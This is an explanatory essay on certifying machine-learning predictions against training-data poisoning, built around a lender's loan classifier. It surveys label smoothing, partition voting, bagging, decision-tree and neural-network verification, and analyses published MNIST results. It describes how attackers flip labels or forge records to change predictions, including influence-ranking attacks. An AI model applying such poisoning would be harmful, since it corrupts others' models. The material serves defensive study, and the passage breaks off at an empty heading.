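To prove that a decision is stable, the lender needs its training set, its training method and the applicant's features. The claim is a mathematical fact about what a known procedure would produce from a specified collection of training sets, so it holds regardless of where the old loans came from or whether the features are related to repayment. If next year's applicants were completely unlike past borrowers, the lender's predictions might be terrible, but the certificates would still be valid.

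No proof based on loan records alone could establish that a lender's prediction about a new applicant is right. With identical records, an identical applicant could either repay or default. The lender's method makes the same prediction in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

The lender would need an assumption that connects the old loans to the new applicant, for example that they all come from the same distribution. Levine and Feizi note that guarantees of overall accuracy assume that training and test data are similar, while guarantees for individual inputs do not. Under strong enough assumptions, some learners can certify that a decision is correct.

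Certified accuracy falls between a guarantee about one prediction and a guarantee about a population. The certificates behind it need no assumption about the distribution, but counting the correct predictions requires test cases with reliable labels, and using the figure as a forecast requires future applicants to resemble those test cases. A lender could therefore have a sound proof that one refusal was stable and still be badly wrong about its certified accuracy next year.

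### When the data are already poisoned

So far, $S$ has been the clean training set. In practice, a lender has a training set $\tilde S$ that someone may already have altered, and it can only measure radii from $\tilde S$. This is often enough, because if an attacker flipped $k$ labels to turn $S$ into $\tilde S$, flipping them back would restore $S$. So if a decision has a certified radius of at least $k$ measured from $\tilde S$, the clean data would have produced the same decision.

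The lender needs only an upper limit on the number of false labels and doesn't have to know which ones they are. Ghitu and Wicker state that the voting method they build on does not assume clean training data, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' algorithm also accepts labels that an attacker may have changed. This is a practical advantage over the population bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues, which require the clean data.

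The theorem must cover the changes that would undo the attack. Flipping a label back is another flip, but removing a forged loan is a deletion, so a certificate that covered only insertions would not help once the forged loans were in the training set. Levine and Feizi's budget avoids this problem by counting both insertions and deletions.

An attack larger than the certified radius can change a prediction, and the changed prediction can have a certified radius of its own. Suppose that, on clean data, an applicant's approval would survive any 40 label flips. An attacker flips 100 labels and turns the approval into a refusal. The lender then calculates a certified radius for the refusal, which could be as large as 59 but not 60, because undoing 60 of the attacker's flips would leave a training set only 40 flips from the clean one, and the approval would return.

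The certificate for 59 flips is valid because the attacker made more changes than it covers. But if the lender believed that nobody could have flipped more than 50 labels, it would wrongly conclude that tampering had not caused the refusal. A large radius is not evidence that the data are clean. To use the radius to draw a conclusion about the clean data, the lender must assume a limit on the attack and support that assumption with separate evidence, such as an audit of the loan records.

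An attacker could also weaken the certificates without changing any decisions. If he flipped 30 labels, the approval that could survive 40 flips would stand, but its radius might fall to 10. A lender whose staff rechecked every decision with a radius below 20 would then have to recheck this one. Enough of these cases could cause long delays.

These complications don't usually affect published results, because researchers calculate certificates from clean benchmark data, as Chen and colleagues did. The resulting figures describe how well predictions would withstand a future attack on that data. A lender with suspect records can calculate radii in the same way, but they may be larger or smaller than the radii it would have obtained from clean versions of those records.

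## How a prediction is made certifiable, and where accuracy is lost

A lender can obtain individual certificates by changing the training method so that each prediction depends only weakly on any one example. Alternatively, it can keep the ordinary method and use software to work out everything the model could have learned.

A changed method is usually less accurate, which affects every applicant even if nobody ever attacks. An unchanged method makes the same decisions as before, but the software often fails to find a proof, so many applicants get a decision without a useful certificate. This lowers the lender's *coverage*, the share of decisions that it can certify at a given budget. Changed methods also have gaps in coverage, because some of their predictions have a certified radius of zero.

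### Smoothing over the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues change the method by adding noise to the labels. Suppose the lender independently flips each of its 10,000 labels with probability $q$, trains a classifier on the result and records its prediction for one applicant. If the lender did this for every possible pattern of flips, it could give each classifier a vote weighted by the probability of its pattern. The prediction with the larger share of the vote would win, and $p$ is that share. This is a form of *randomized smoothing*, which earlier researchers had used against evasion by adding noise to the input.

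An attacker's flip has only a limited effect on the vote. If the noise flips each label with probability $q=0.3$, a loan recorded as repaid keeps that label with probability 70%. If an attacker changes the record to "defaulted", the noise changes it back with probability 30%. The attack changes how likely each noisy training set is, but every set that was possible before is still possible, so a class with a large enough lead in the vote still wins.

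To find out how large, Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each label the attacker flips adds $(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ to the divergence. By a general theorem about smoothing, the winner stays the same as long as the total is at most $-\tfrac12\log(4p(1-p))$. This allowance is zero for a tied vote and grows as $p$ approaches 1. Dividing it by the amount that each flip adds, and rounding down, gives the certified radius:

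$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(4p(1-p))}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{q}{1-q}}\right\rfloor .$$

With $q=0.3$, the denominator is about −0.678. A 99% vote makes the numerator −3.229, so the ratio is 4.76 and the certificate covers 4 flips. Certifying each further flip roughly halves the share of the vote that the losing side may have. Certifying 500 flips, about 4% of the labels in MNIST 1/7, requires a share of at most about $10^{-148}$.

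No lender could establish such a tiny share by sampling. If it trained a million classifiers on noisy labels and they all agreed, it could be 95% confident that the losing share was below about three in a million, which would certify only 16 flips.

### Calculating the vote without sampling

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by choosing a classifier that is simple enough to analyse. They turn each example into a list of numerical features, for instance with a neural network trained on other data. They then fit a linear rule by *least squares*, which minimises the squared differences between the rule's scores and the labels, coded as 0 and 1. Let $X$ contain the features of the training examples, one row for each, let $y$ be their labels, and let $h$ be the row of features for the new applicant. The applicant's score is

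$$h\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y=\alpha^\top y,\qquad\text{where}\quad \alpha=X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}h^\top,$$

and the classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least ½. The constant $\lambda$ sets the amount of *regularization*, which keeps the rule's weights small so that it follows noisy labels less closely.

The list $\alpha$ contains 10,000 numbers, one for each past loan, and does not depend on the labels. The score is the sum of the numbers for loans labelled 1. When the lender adds noise to the labels, the score becomes a weighted sum of independent coin tosses, so the lender can work out the vote without retraining.

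The *Chernoff bound* limits how often such a sum strays far from its average. If $\tilde y$ stands for the noisy labels, then for any $t>0$

$$\Pr\big(\alpha^\top\tilde y\le\tfrac12\big)\;\le\; e^{t/2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_i\tilde y_i}\big].$$

Each loan contributes one factor to the product, which is $q+(1-q)e^{-t\alpha_i}$ if its label is 1 and $(1-q)+qe^{-t\alpha_i}$ if it is 0. Every value of $t$ gives a valid bound, and a standard numerical method quickly finds the lowest. If the lowest bound is $10^{-148}$, label 0 gets at most that share of the vote, and the lender can put the corresponding value of $p$ into the radius formula. The calculation uses no random numbers, so the certificate doesn't have the small chance of error that comes with sampling.

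The resulting radius is conservative because the Chernoff bound can overstate the losing side's share and the radius formula is itself loose. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a combinatorial calculation that certifies about twice as many flips from the same vote, although preparing it can take a lot of computation.

The proof holds only if $\alpha$ stays fixed when labels change, so neither the features nor $\lambda$ may depend on the labels. In the experiments, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues set $\lambda$ by a formula that includes an estimate computed from the labels. An attacker who flips labels could shift this estimate, and the theorem does not account for that.

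A fixed $\alpha$ also allows a more direct certificate. Each flip changes the score by a known amount, so the lender can rank the past loans by how far flipping each one would push the score towards ½, then count how many flips it takes to reach ½. This count gives the exact radius of the plain least-squares classifier, without any noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the ranking only to attack their own classifier, and they treat the noiseless version as uncertified. They do not report whether adding noise produces larger radii than this count, and the case for adding noise to least squares depends on that comparison.

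### What the noise costs

More noise makes each attacker's flip matter less, so the same vote certifies more flips. The formula gives these figures:

| Probability of flipping each label, $q$ | Flips certified by a 99% vote | Largest losing share that certifies 500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | about $10^{-764}$ |
| 0.3 | 4 | about $10^{-148}$ |
| 0.4 | 19 | about $10^{-36}$ |
| 0.45 | 80 | about $5\times10^{-10}$ |
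| 0.475 | 322 | about 0.0017 |

At $q=0.475$, an attacker who flips a "repaid" label only reduces the chance that the loan appears as repaid from 52.5% to 47.5%. At $q=0.5$, every loan would be equally likely to appear as repaid or not repaid, so flipping labels would have no effect, but the classifier could not learn anything from them.

Noise hides the information in clean labels in the same way. On average, it shrinks the difference between a label of 1 and a label of 0 to $1-2q$, which is 0.4 at $q=0.3$ and 0.05 at $q=0.475$. The random variation does not shrink, so the vote gets closer. A closer vote reduces the radius, and faint patterns in the data may disappear. The best value of $q$ therefore depends on the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues used values of 0.3 and above for the digits 1 and 7, but as low as 0.0001 for the Dogfish photographs. Regularization lowers accuracy further. Without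 it, their digit classifier was almost perfect on clean data but certified far fewer flips.

### Splitting the data among voters

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and predicts whatever most of them predict. It adds no noise. Suppose the lender splits its 10,000 loans into 25 groups of about 400. For one applicant, 17 classifiers predict "will repay" and 8 predict "will default".

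Inserting or deleting one loan affects one group, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from "repay" to "default", which cuts the lead from 9 to 7. After four changes the vote is at worst 13 to 12, and the prediction stands. A fifth change could make it 12 to 13, so the certified radius is 4. In general, if $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning label $c$ and $n_{c'}$ for a rival $c'$, the radius is

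$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The proof does not rely on a theory of how the voters learn, so they can be deep neural networks. It assumes that a single forged loan could completely control the classifier trained on it. This assumption is usually too pessimistic, but it keeps the proof short.

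But the way the lender forms the groups matters. If it put the first 400 loans in the file into one group, the next 400 into another, and so on, an attacker could change all 25 groups by inserting one record at the top, which would push a loan across every boundary. Levine and Feizi therefore use a *hash function*, a fixed rule that assigns each example to a group according to its own contents. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of groups and use the remainder to choose the group. They also fix the random seeds and the order of the examples, so that an unchanged group always produces the same classifier.

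The voters lose accuracy because each learns from 400 loans instead of 10,000. Using fewer, larger groups would make them more accurate but lower the maximum radius, which cannot exceed half the number of voters. With 25 voters, even a unanimous vote certifies only 12 changes. To certify 100 changes, the lender would need about 200 voters, each trained on 50 loans, and all of them would have to agree.

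When the attacker can only flip labels, the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. The features are trustworthy, so Levine and Feizi let every voter use the features of the whole training set but only the labels from its own group. They also assign examples to groups without using the labels, so a flip affects only one group. The table gives their results for the full MNIST collection of ten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and German traffic signs. The last column is the number of changes at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

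| Data | Attacker can | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | insert or delete | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | insert or delete | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST | flip labels | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | insert or delete | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | insert or delete | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
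| CIFAR-10 | flip labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | flip labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | insert or delete | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | flip labels | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

With 3,000 voters on MNIST, each voter learns from about 20 images and is wrong more often than right. The vote is still 93.4% accurate, presumably because the mistaken votes are spread over the nine other digits. On the photographs, going from 50 voters to 250 lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points and also reduced the number of changes certified, because the voters had become too weak to produce large leads.

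For label flips on the same photographs, increasing the number of voters from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two points and raised the number of flips certified for half the images from 25 to 392. These voters share features learned from all 50,000 photographs, so each needs only a few labels. On MNIST 1/7, a specialised version reached 95.5% accuracy, with every correct prediction certified against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels. This result is probably so strong mainly because ones and sevens are easy to separate without labels, so it is limited evidence of how the method would do on loans.

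### Random samples and overlapping groups

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) uses *bagging*, a long-established method that trains each voter on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. If an attacker has altered 100 of the lender's 10,000 loans and each sample has 50 loans, a sample contains none of the altered loans with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. The attacker can influence only the remaining 40% of the vote.

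The prediction is safe as long as this share is less than half of the winner's lead. If the winner has 98% of the vote and the runner-up 2%, the lender can certify the prediction against up to 129 altered loans. With samples of 500 loans the voters would be more accurate, but the lender could certify against only 13 with the same lead. Jia and colleagues proved that nobody can certify against more altered loans from these vote shares without assumptions about how the voters learn.

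The lender has to estimate the vote shares, because it cannot train a classifier on every possible sample. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 voters and allowed a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set was wrong. Their classifier abstained when the vote was too close to call. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that the chance of a mistake builds up in a service that keeps making new decisions. Partition voting avoids this problem because it counts a fixed set of votes exactly.

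On MNIST, bagging correctly classified and certified 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues give 92.1% for partition voting with 1,200 voters and a budget of 100, but that budget covers only 50 altered images, because altering an image uses two units of partition voting's budget and one of bagging's. Against 100 altered images, a budget of 200, partition voting's certified accuracy is 86.5%.

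Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with an extension of smoothing over labels that adds noise to the pixels as well. Replacing one MNIST image can change 784 pixels and a label, which uses up to 785 units of the certified budget. With 50 poisoned images in MNIST 1/7, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was zero, compared with 96.95% for bagging. Smoothing over labels alone works partly because each example has only one label to protect.

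Wang and colleagues' own method, Finite Aggregation, gets larger certificates by reusing each example. Suppose the lender cuts its data into 625 small parts instead of 25 groups and trains 625 voters, each on 25 of the parts. Each voter still learns from about 400 loans, but each loan is now used to train 25 voters. If the vote splits in the same proportions as before, it is 425 to 200.

One changed loan can affect 25 votes, but some of those already go to the losing side, so the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. If the 25 votes split in the same proportions as all the votes, only 17 can switch, which reduces the lead by 34. The lead of 225 then survives six changed loans, whereas the original 25 groups could certify only four. In practice, some loans affect more of the winner's votes than others, and the certificate must assume that the attacker picks those loans.

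The gain requires more computing time but does not reduce accuracy. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues increased the number of voters from 1,200 to 38,400, and certified accuracy at 300 changes rose from 77.1% to 80.2%, while accuracy on clean data went from 95.8% to 95.9%. On CIFAR-10 with 10 changes, certified accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, again with about the same clean accuracy.

Better use of small training sets can help more. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the same three researchers changed only how they augmented the voters' training images, varying them artificially to get more out of each one. This doubled the certified robustness of partition voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. The accuracy lost by splitting the data therefore depends heavily on how much a learner can learn from a small share of it.

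### Checking an ordinary decision tree

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, did not change the learning algorithm. A decision tree classifies an applicant by a series of questions, such as whether her income is above some level. At each step, the training algorithm picks the question that best separates the labels, and the prediction is the most common label among past loans with the same answers. Their tool, Antidote, tries to prove that this algorithm would have produced the same prediction from every training set within the budget.

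The attacker in their study can only add examples. If he may have added up to $n$, the clean training set is the lender's present one with at most $n$ examples removed. Antidote represents all the possible clean sets by the present training set and the number $n$, and runs the training algorithm on that representation.

Suppose an applicant's answers lead to a group of nine past loans, of which seven were repaid and two defaulted, and up to two loans in the training set may be forged. If both forgeries are among the repaid loans, five of the seven genuine loans were repaid. If both are among the defaults, all seven genuine loans were repaid. The repaid share of genuine loans is therefore between 5/7 and 1, so the prediction is "repay" in every case.

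The forged loans might also have changed which question the tree uses. Antidote calculates a range of possible scores for each candidate question, keeps every question that might have scored best, and follows the applicant through each. It doesn't build the whole tree, because an applicant takes only one path through it.

These ranges sometimes include combinations that no real training set could produce. A proof from Antidote is always valid, but the tool can fail to prove that a stable prediction is stable. It can reduce this problem by keeping the possible cases separate instead of merging them, but this takes much more time and memory. On a black-and-white version of MNIST 1/7, with trees up to three levels deep and 64 added images, the merged version certified 15 of 100 test digits in an average of 0.7 seconds each. Keeping the cases separate raised this to 52, but took an average of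 32 seconds per digit and eleven times as much memory.

On the ordinary greyscale digits, a decision tree that applies at most two tests to each image is 97.6% accurate. Antidote proved 38 of the 100 test digits safe against 64 added images. It took 90 seconds to prove one digit, a 7, safe against 192 added images. Checking this by brute force would have meant training about $10^{432}$ trees. A lender would lose no accuracy by running such a tool on a tree it already used. But if its results matched those for 64 added images, it would have no certificate for 62 of every 100 decisions, and it could not tell which of these an attacker could change.

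A lender might still lose accuracy indirectly, by choosing a simpler tree so that the tool can finish in time. Trees with up to four questions are 98.7% accurate on these digits. But with three questions and separate cases, Antidote exceeded its one-hour limit on every greyscale digit, even at a budget of 0.05% of the training set.

Antidote also predates the smoothing paper, which describes its classifier as the first individually certified defence against any type of data poisoning. Drews and colleagues posted their work in December 2019, and their definition of a robust prediction is the same as that of an individual certificate. Rosenfeld and colleagues were therefore not the first to certify individual predictions against poisoning, though they may well have been the first to design a classifier for this purpose.

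### Following a neural network through training

A neural network is harder to check because training adjusts all of its weights many times. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the errors on that batch, and moves the weights slightly that way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range for each weight through these steps instead of a single value.

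Each weight starts at a known value. At every training step, the software works out the lowest and highest values the weight could reach if an attacker had altered up to $n$ of the examples. At the end of training, these ranges contain every network the attacker could have produced. If all the networks within the ranges give an applicant the same answer, the decision is certified. The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

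The ranges also contain many networks that no attack could produce. The examples that would raise one weight the most are rarely those that would raise another the most, but the method assumes that the attacker can do both at once. This excess builds up with each step. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful certificates often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. In tests on retinal scans, they could also raise certified accuracy by adjusting a limit on how far each example moves the weights, but ordinary accuracy fell. So although the method can check any network trained in this way, getting good coverage may require changing the training and accepting some loss of accuracy.

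In the retinal study, the network learned to recognise signs of disease, and the researchers then retrained its last layer on scans of a condition it had not seen. Each batch had 3,000 of these scans, whose labels might be false. With up to about 600 false labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining. A hospital could therefore have known that retraining on these scans would improve the network's accuracy, even if a fifth of them were mislabelled.

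Tasks with many classes give looser ranges. On the ten MNIST digits, partition voting gave stronger guarantees against label flips than Sosnin and colleagues' method in every case they tested, and their method beat label smoothing only when there were few flips. But their method took a few seconds, while they estimated that partition voting with 3,000 networks would take about 20 hours. That estimate may be high, since Levine and Feizi's timings for the label-flip version come to about eight hours on one processor, excluding the time to learn the shared features. A lender could also train the networks in parallel.

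### Exact answers for small problems

The software can find narrower ranges by analysing all the weights and training steps together. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on 128 artificial data points in two interlocking crescents, with a model of 10 weights and an attacker who could flip one label. The quick method took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. An exact calculation reduced the width to 15, but took 54 minutes.

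*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact calculation to include the test predictions. It expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final predictions as one large optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each training example that records whether the attacker alters it. The solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a proven upper limit on the damage. When the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit, the lender knows the true worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

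Their answers hold for a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples, and are exact for the network as it is actually trained. The certificates of Sabanayagam and colleagues are exact for an idealised network of infinite width, but only approximate for a real one.

The three experiments are tiny and use only linear models. One uses 80 records of iris flowers, eight of which the attacker may replace with anything. Another predicts the progress of diabetes from 320 patient records, and the attacker may adjust 50 of the outcomes by a limited amount. The third uses 100 points in the crescent pattern. On the crescents, the solver could prove within its one-hour limit that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. The faster range methods gave a guaranteed test accuracy of 0% on these small datasets, so the exact approach does provide useful guarantees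 that they cannot.

These experiments measure damage to a whole test set or to the training process, so the guarantees concern total error. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to apply the same calculation to chosen predictions, which would give exact individual certificates, but they do not test it. The calculation could not resolve six flips within an hour on the crescent problem, and a lender with 10,000 loans has a hundred times as many records.

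## What 94.5% against 99.1% on MNIST 1/7 means

Both figures are non-robust accuracies, the share of test images a classifier gets right when nobody has tampered with the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues quote them to show that their label-smoothing classifier stays "reasonably competitive" with an undefended one.

On the 2,163 test images, the certified classifier's 94.5% accuracy means about 119 errors, and the undefended classifier's 99.1% means about 19. The certified classifier makes about six times as many errors and misclassifies at least 100 images that the undefended one gets right. Chance in the choice of test images could move the 4.6-percentage-point gap by about a point either way, so chance alone does not explain it.

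*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) reports an experiment in which poisoning 20% of the training data for the same two digits multiplied the average error rate by 6.0. Switching to the certified classifier multiplies the errors by about as much, even without an attack. The experiments differ in their details, so the close match is a coincidence.

The two accuracies also don't measure certified robustness. A classifier could be 94.5% accurate and have a certified radius of zero on every image. One has to compare how both classifiers perform when someone flips labels to see what is gained in return for the lost accuracy.

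### The two classifiers under attack

The table compares Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier, which flips each label with probability $q=0.3$, to the undefended classifier. In both columns, the attacker may choose a different set of labels to flip for every test image.

| Labels flipped | Share of training labels | Certified classifier: correct and proved unchanged | Undefended classifier: still correct after the attacks tried |
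|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 3.8% | 74.7% | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 57.3% | 15.0% |
| 1,500 | 11.5% | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | 40.9% | 0.7% |

The certified column is a proved lower bound on accuracy under attack. The undefended column is an upper bound, because accuracy was measured under particular attacks and a stronger attack could lower it further.

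Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks "quite rudimentary". For each test image, they ranked the training images in two ways, by how close they were to it and by an estimate of how much flipping each label would affect the prediction. They flipped labels in each order until the prediction changed, and kept whichever attack needed fewer flips.

Finding the smallest successful attack can be very hard. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, when the attacker knows only that the classifier is linear, so no known method solves every case quickly. They instead compute a lower and an upper limit on the number of label flips needed. Their tool did better than an earlier one that estimates each label's influence, as one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' attacks does,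 even though the earlier tool had access to the classifier and its training method. In one case, from another collection of handwritten digits, relabelling two training images out of thousands could make a linear classifier label a 0 as a 4.

This indirectly suggests that the undefended column may be too high. Gupta and colleagues count how many labels must be flipped for some linear classifier to fit the altered labels and give the wrong answer. An actual training method might choose a different classifier that fits the same labels.

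The certified classifier overtakes the undefended one somewhere between 100 and 500 flips, probably nearer 100, where their accuracies differ by about two and a half points, than 500, where they differ by 28. The crossing may come earlier than the table suggests, since any error in the table would understate the certified classifier's accuracy or overstate the undefended one's.

When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier, its accuracy fell to within 10 points of the certified figure. The true worst-case accuracy at 500 flips is therefore between 74.7% and about 85%.

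The remaining 25.3% of images at 500 flips are the 5.5% that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack and the 19.8% that it gets right but without a certificate that the prediction would survive. Some of the wrong predictions may also have certificates, but certified accuracy does not count them. The share of all predictions with a certificate for 500 flips lies between 74.7% and 80.2%, but the paper does not report it. At one flip, only about 11 images are correctly classified without a certificate.

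### Which classifier was 94.5% accurate?

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested four noise levels on these digits but do not state which gave 94.5%. Their table of certified accuracies suggests it was $q=0.3$.

| Noise $q$ | 1 flip | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 46.8% | 40.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 85.7% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
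| 0.45 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| 0.475 | 72.9% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 63.8% |

The 94.5% appears to be the non-robust accuracy at noise level $q=0.3$, though this is an inference from the certified accuracies. Certified accuracy at one flip cannot exceed non-robust accuracy, and it should be only slightly lower, since certified accuracy falls by less than a point between one flip and ten at every noise level. At $q=0.3$, certified accuracy at one flip is 94.0%, half a point below 94.5%. The next closest is 86.6%, at $q=0.4$, so it is hard to see how another noise level could fit.

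The best certificates at large budgets come from classifiers other than the one with 94.5% accuracy. Levine and Feizi describe the method as having a clean accuracy of 94.5% and a best certified accuracy below 70% for attacks of up to 2,000 flips. A reader could easily miss that these figures describe different classifiers. The best result at 2,000 flips, 63.8%, comes from $q=0.475$, where accuracy without an attack is probably not much above 73%. The classifier with 94.5% accuracy has a certified accuracy of 40.9% at 2,000 flips.

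The best noise level depends on how large an attack one expects. Of the four levels, $q=0.3$ is best at budgets up to 500 flips, and $q=0.475$ is best from 1,000 flips upwards. Someone worried about 1,000 flips could raise certified accuracy from 57.3% to 66.7% by choosing the noisier classifier, but would lose roughly another 20 points of everyday accuracy. They would have to choose without knowing how many labels an attacker could reach.

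### Compared with a constant answer

The constant classifier described earlier is right about half the time at any budget. *Label Sanitization* reports 6,742 training images of one digit and 6,265 of the other, so always naming the more common digit would be right about 52% of the time if the test images have the same mix. The answer has to be fixed in advance, because an attacker could reverse a rule that picks the more common training label with 239 flips.

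Rosenfeld and colleagues say the constant classifier is not a very meaningful baseline, but it helps in reading the table. At $q=0.3$, certified accuracy drops below 50% somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 flips. Beyond that point, the certificates guarantee fewer correct answers than always predicting the same digit would give. The undefended classifier falls below 50% by 500 flips. When presenting the work to a wider audience, Rosenfeld said that with about 4% of the labels flipped, the undefended classifier does worse than random guessing, while the certified one keeps 75% accuracy.

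The noisiest classifier stays above 50% throughout, with 63.8% at 2,000 flips. But its certificates are stable largely because its accuracy is low to begin with and has little room to fall.

### What the 4.6 points pay for

The two classifiers differ in more than whether they have certificates, so the gap between 99.1% and 94.5% can't be attributed to certification alone.

For the undefended classifier, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network on the clean data. They then froze all but its top layer, which makes it equivalent to logistic regression on the features the network had learned. For the certified classifier, they trained a network on the other eight digits and used it to turn each image of a 1 or a 7 into 50 numbers. They then fitted a classifier to these numbers by least squares, with regularization and label noise. The differences in features, fitting method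 and noise could all affect accuracy.

Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from regularization. The version without regularization was almost 100% accurate on clean data, so the features can separate the digits nearly perfectly, and label noise alone does not prevent this.

In return, regularization gave much higher certified accuracy at almost every budget. Without it, classifiers trained on different noisy versions of the labels disagree more often, so the vote is closer.

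The same adjustment works without any label noise. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), the regularization constant $\lambda$ of an ordinary linear model controls a trade-off between accuracy and the share of predictions that stay the same when some training labels are wrong. So some of the robustness in Rosenfeld and colleagues' table may be due to regularization rather than to smoothing the labels.

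A certificate also doesn't have to change the classifier. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) computes exact certificates for ordinary least squares without changing the training method. Its method changes the labels that could move the prediction most, as does the direct count described earlier for least squares without noise.

They were mainly concerned with honest error and social bias in the labels rather than sabotage. In one example, a company predicts a new employee's salary from what it pays existing staff, and wants to know whether the offer would change if it corrected a gender pay gap in its records. But the mathematics also covers an attacker who flips labels in a two-class problem, and using it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

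A least-squares classifier on Rosenfeld and colleagues' 50 features, with little or no regularization, might therefore be almost 100% accurate and have exact certificates, though those certificates could be small. Rosenfeld and colleagues report only smoothed certificates for the unregularized version, and these may understate its true robustness. Their graphs include a version without label noise to indicate how good the features are, but their tables give no figures for it.

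The 4.6-point drop in accuracy therefore reflects the particular design Rosenfeld and colleagues used, not just certification itself. They chose it because it gave good certificates over a wide range of budgets. Someone worried about only a few flips might have chosen a more accurate design.

### How common would attacks have to be?

The certified classifier makes more mistakes when there is no attack and fewer under a large one. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not work out how common attacks would have to be for it to make fewer mistakes overall, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

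Suppose attackers target a share $\pi$ of the people a classifier judges, and can flip $r$ labels for each. Let $C_r$ be the certified classifier's accuracy on the people targeted and $U_r$ the undefended classifier's. Everyone else gets the ordinary accuracy of 94.5% or 99.1%. The two classifiers have the same expected accuracy when

$$(1-\pi)(0.991-0.945)=\pi\,(C_r-U_r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{0.046}{0.046+C_r-U_r}.$$

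At 500 flips, $C_r-U_r$ is $0.747-0.467=0.280$, which gives a break-even share of about 14%. For example, if attackers targeted 141 people out of 1,000, either classifier would make about 917 correct decisions. The break-even share is about 10% at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 flips. At 100 flips there is no break-even point, because the certified classifier has lower accuracy in the table with or without an attack.

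These shares are upper limits because the table understates the certified classifier's advantage under attack. A better attack on the undefended classifier would reduce $U_r$, and a tighter proof would increase $C_r$. Either would lower the break-even share, but not below about 4.6% with these ordinary accuracies. At that share, the certified classifier's extra errors on people who aren't targeted would cancel out its advantage even if every attack on the undefended classifier succeeded and none on the certified one did.

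The calculation also depends on several assumptions that have nothing to do with how good the attacks or proofs are:

- Attackers choose targets who are typical of the test set. In practice they might pick people whose predictions are easy to change, or have no choice at all, like an applicant who wants his own loan approved.
- Poisoning aimed at one person leaves everyone else's decision alone. In fact, 500 false labels may also cause errors for other people, and the table does not show which classifier would suffer more from this.
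- Each target gets a separately poisoned training set. A lender that trains its classifier once would face a single set of flips, which an attacker could not tailor to 14% of all applicants individually.
- Every error costs the same, whether it is an honest mistake or the result of an attack, and whichever way the decision goes.

The last assumption probably matters most. Suppose an attacker with 500 flips targets one person in 10,000. If the digit figures carried over, the certified classifier would make about 460 extra mistakes and prevent, on average, about 0.28 of a mistake for the person targeted. Using it would be justified only if an error for that person were roughly 1,600 times as bad as an ordinary error. That weighting may be defensible for some decisions, but the undefended classifier is better on expected accuracy alone when targeted attacks are rare.

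### Accuracy and certificates on harder data

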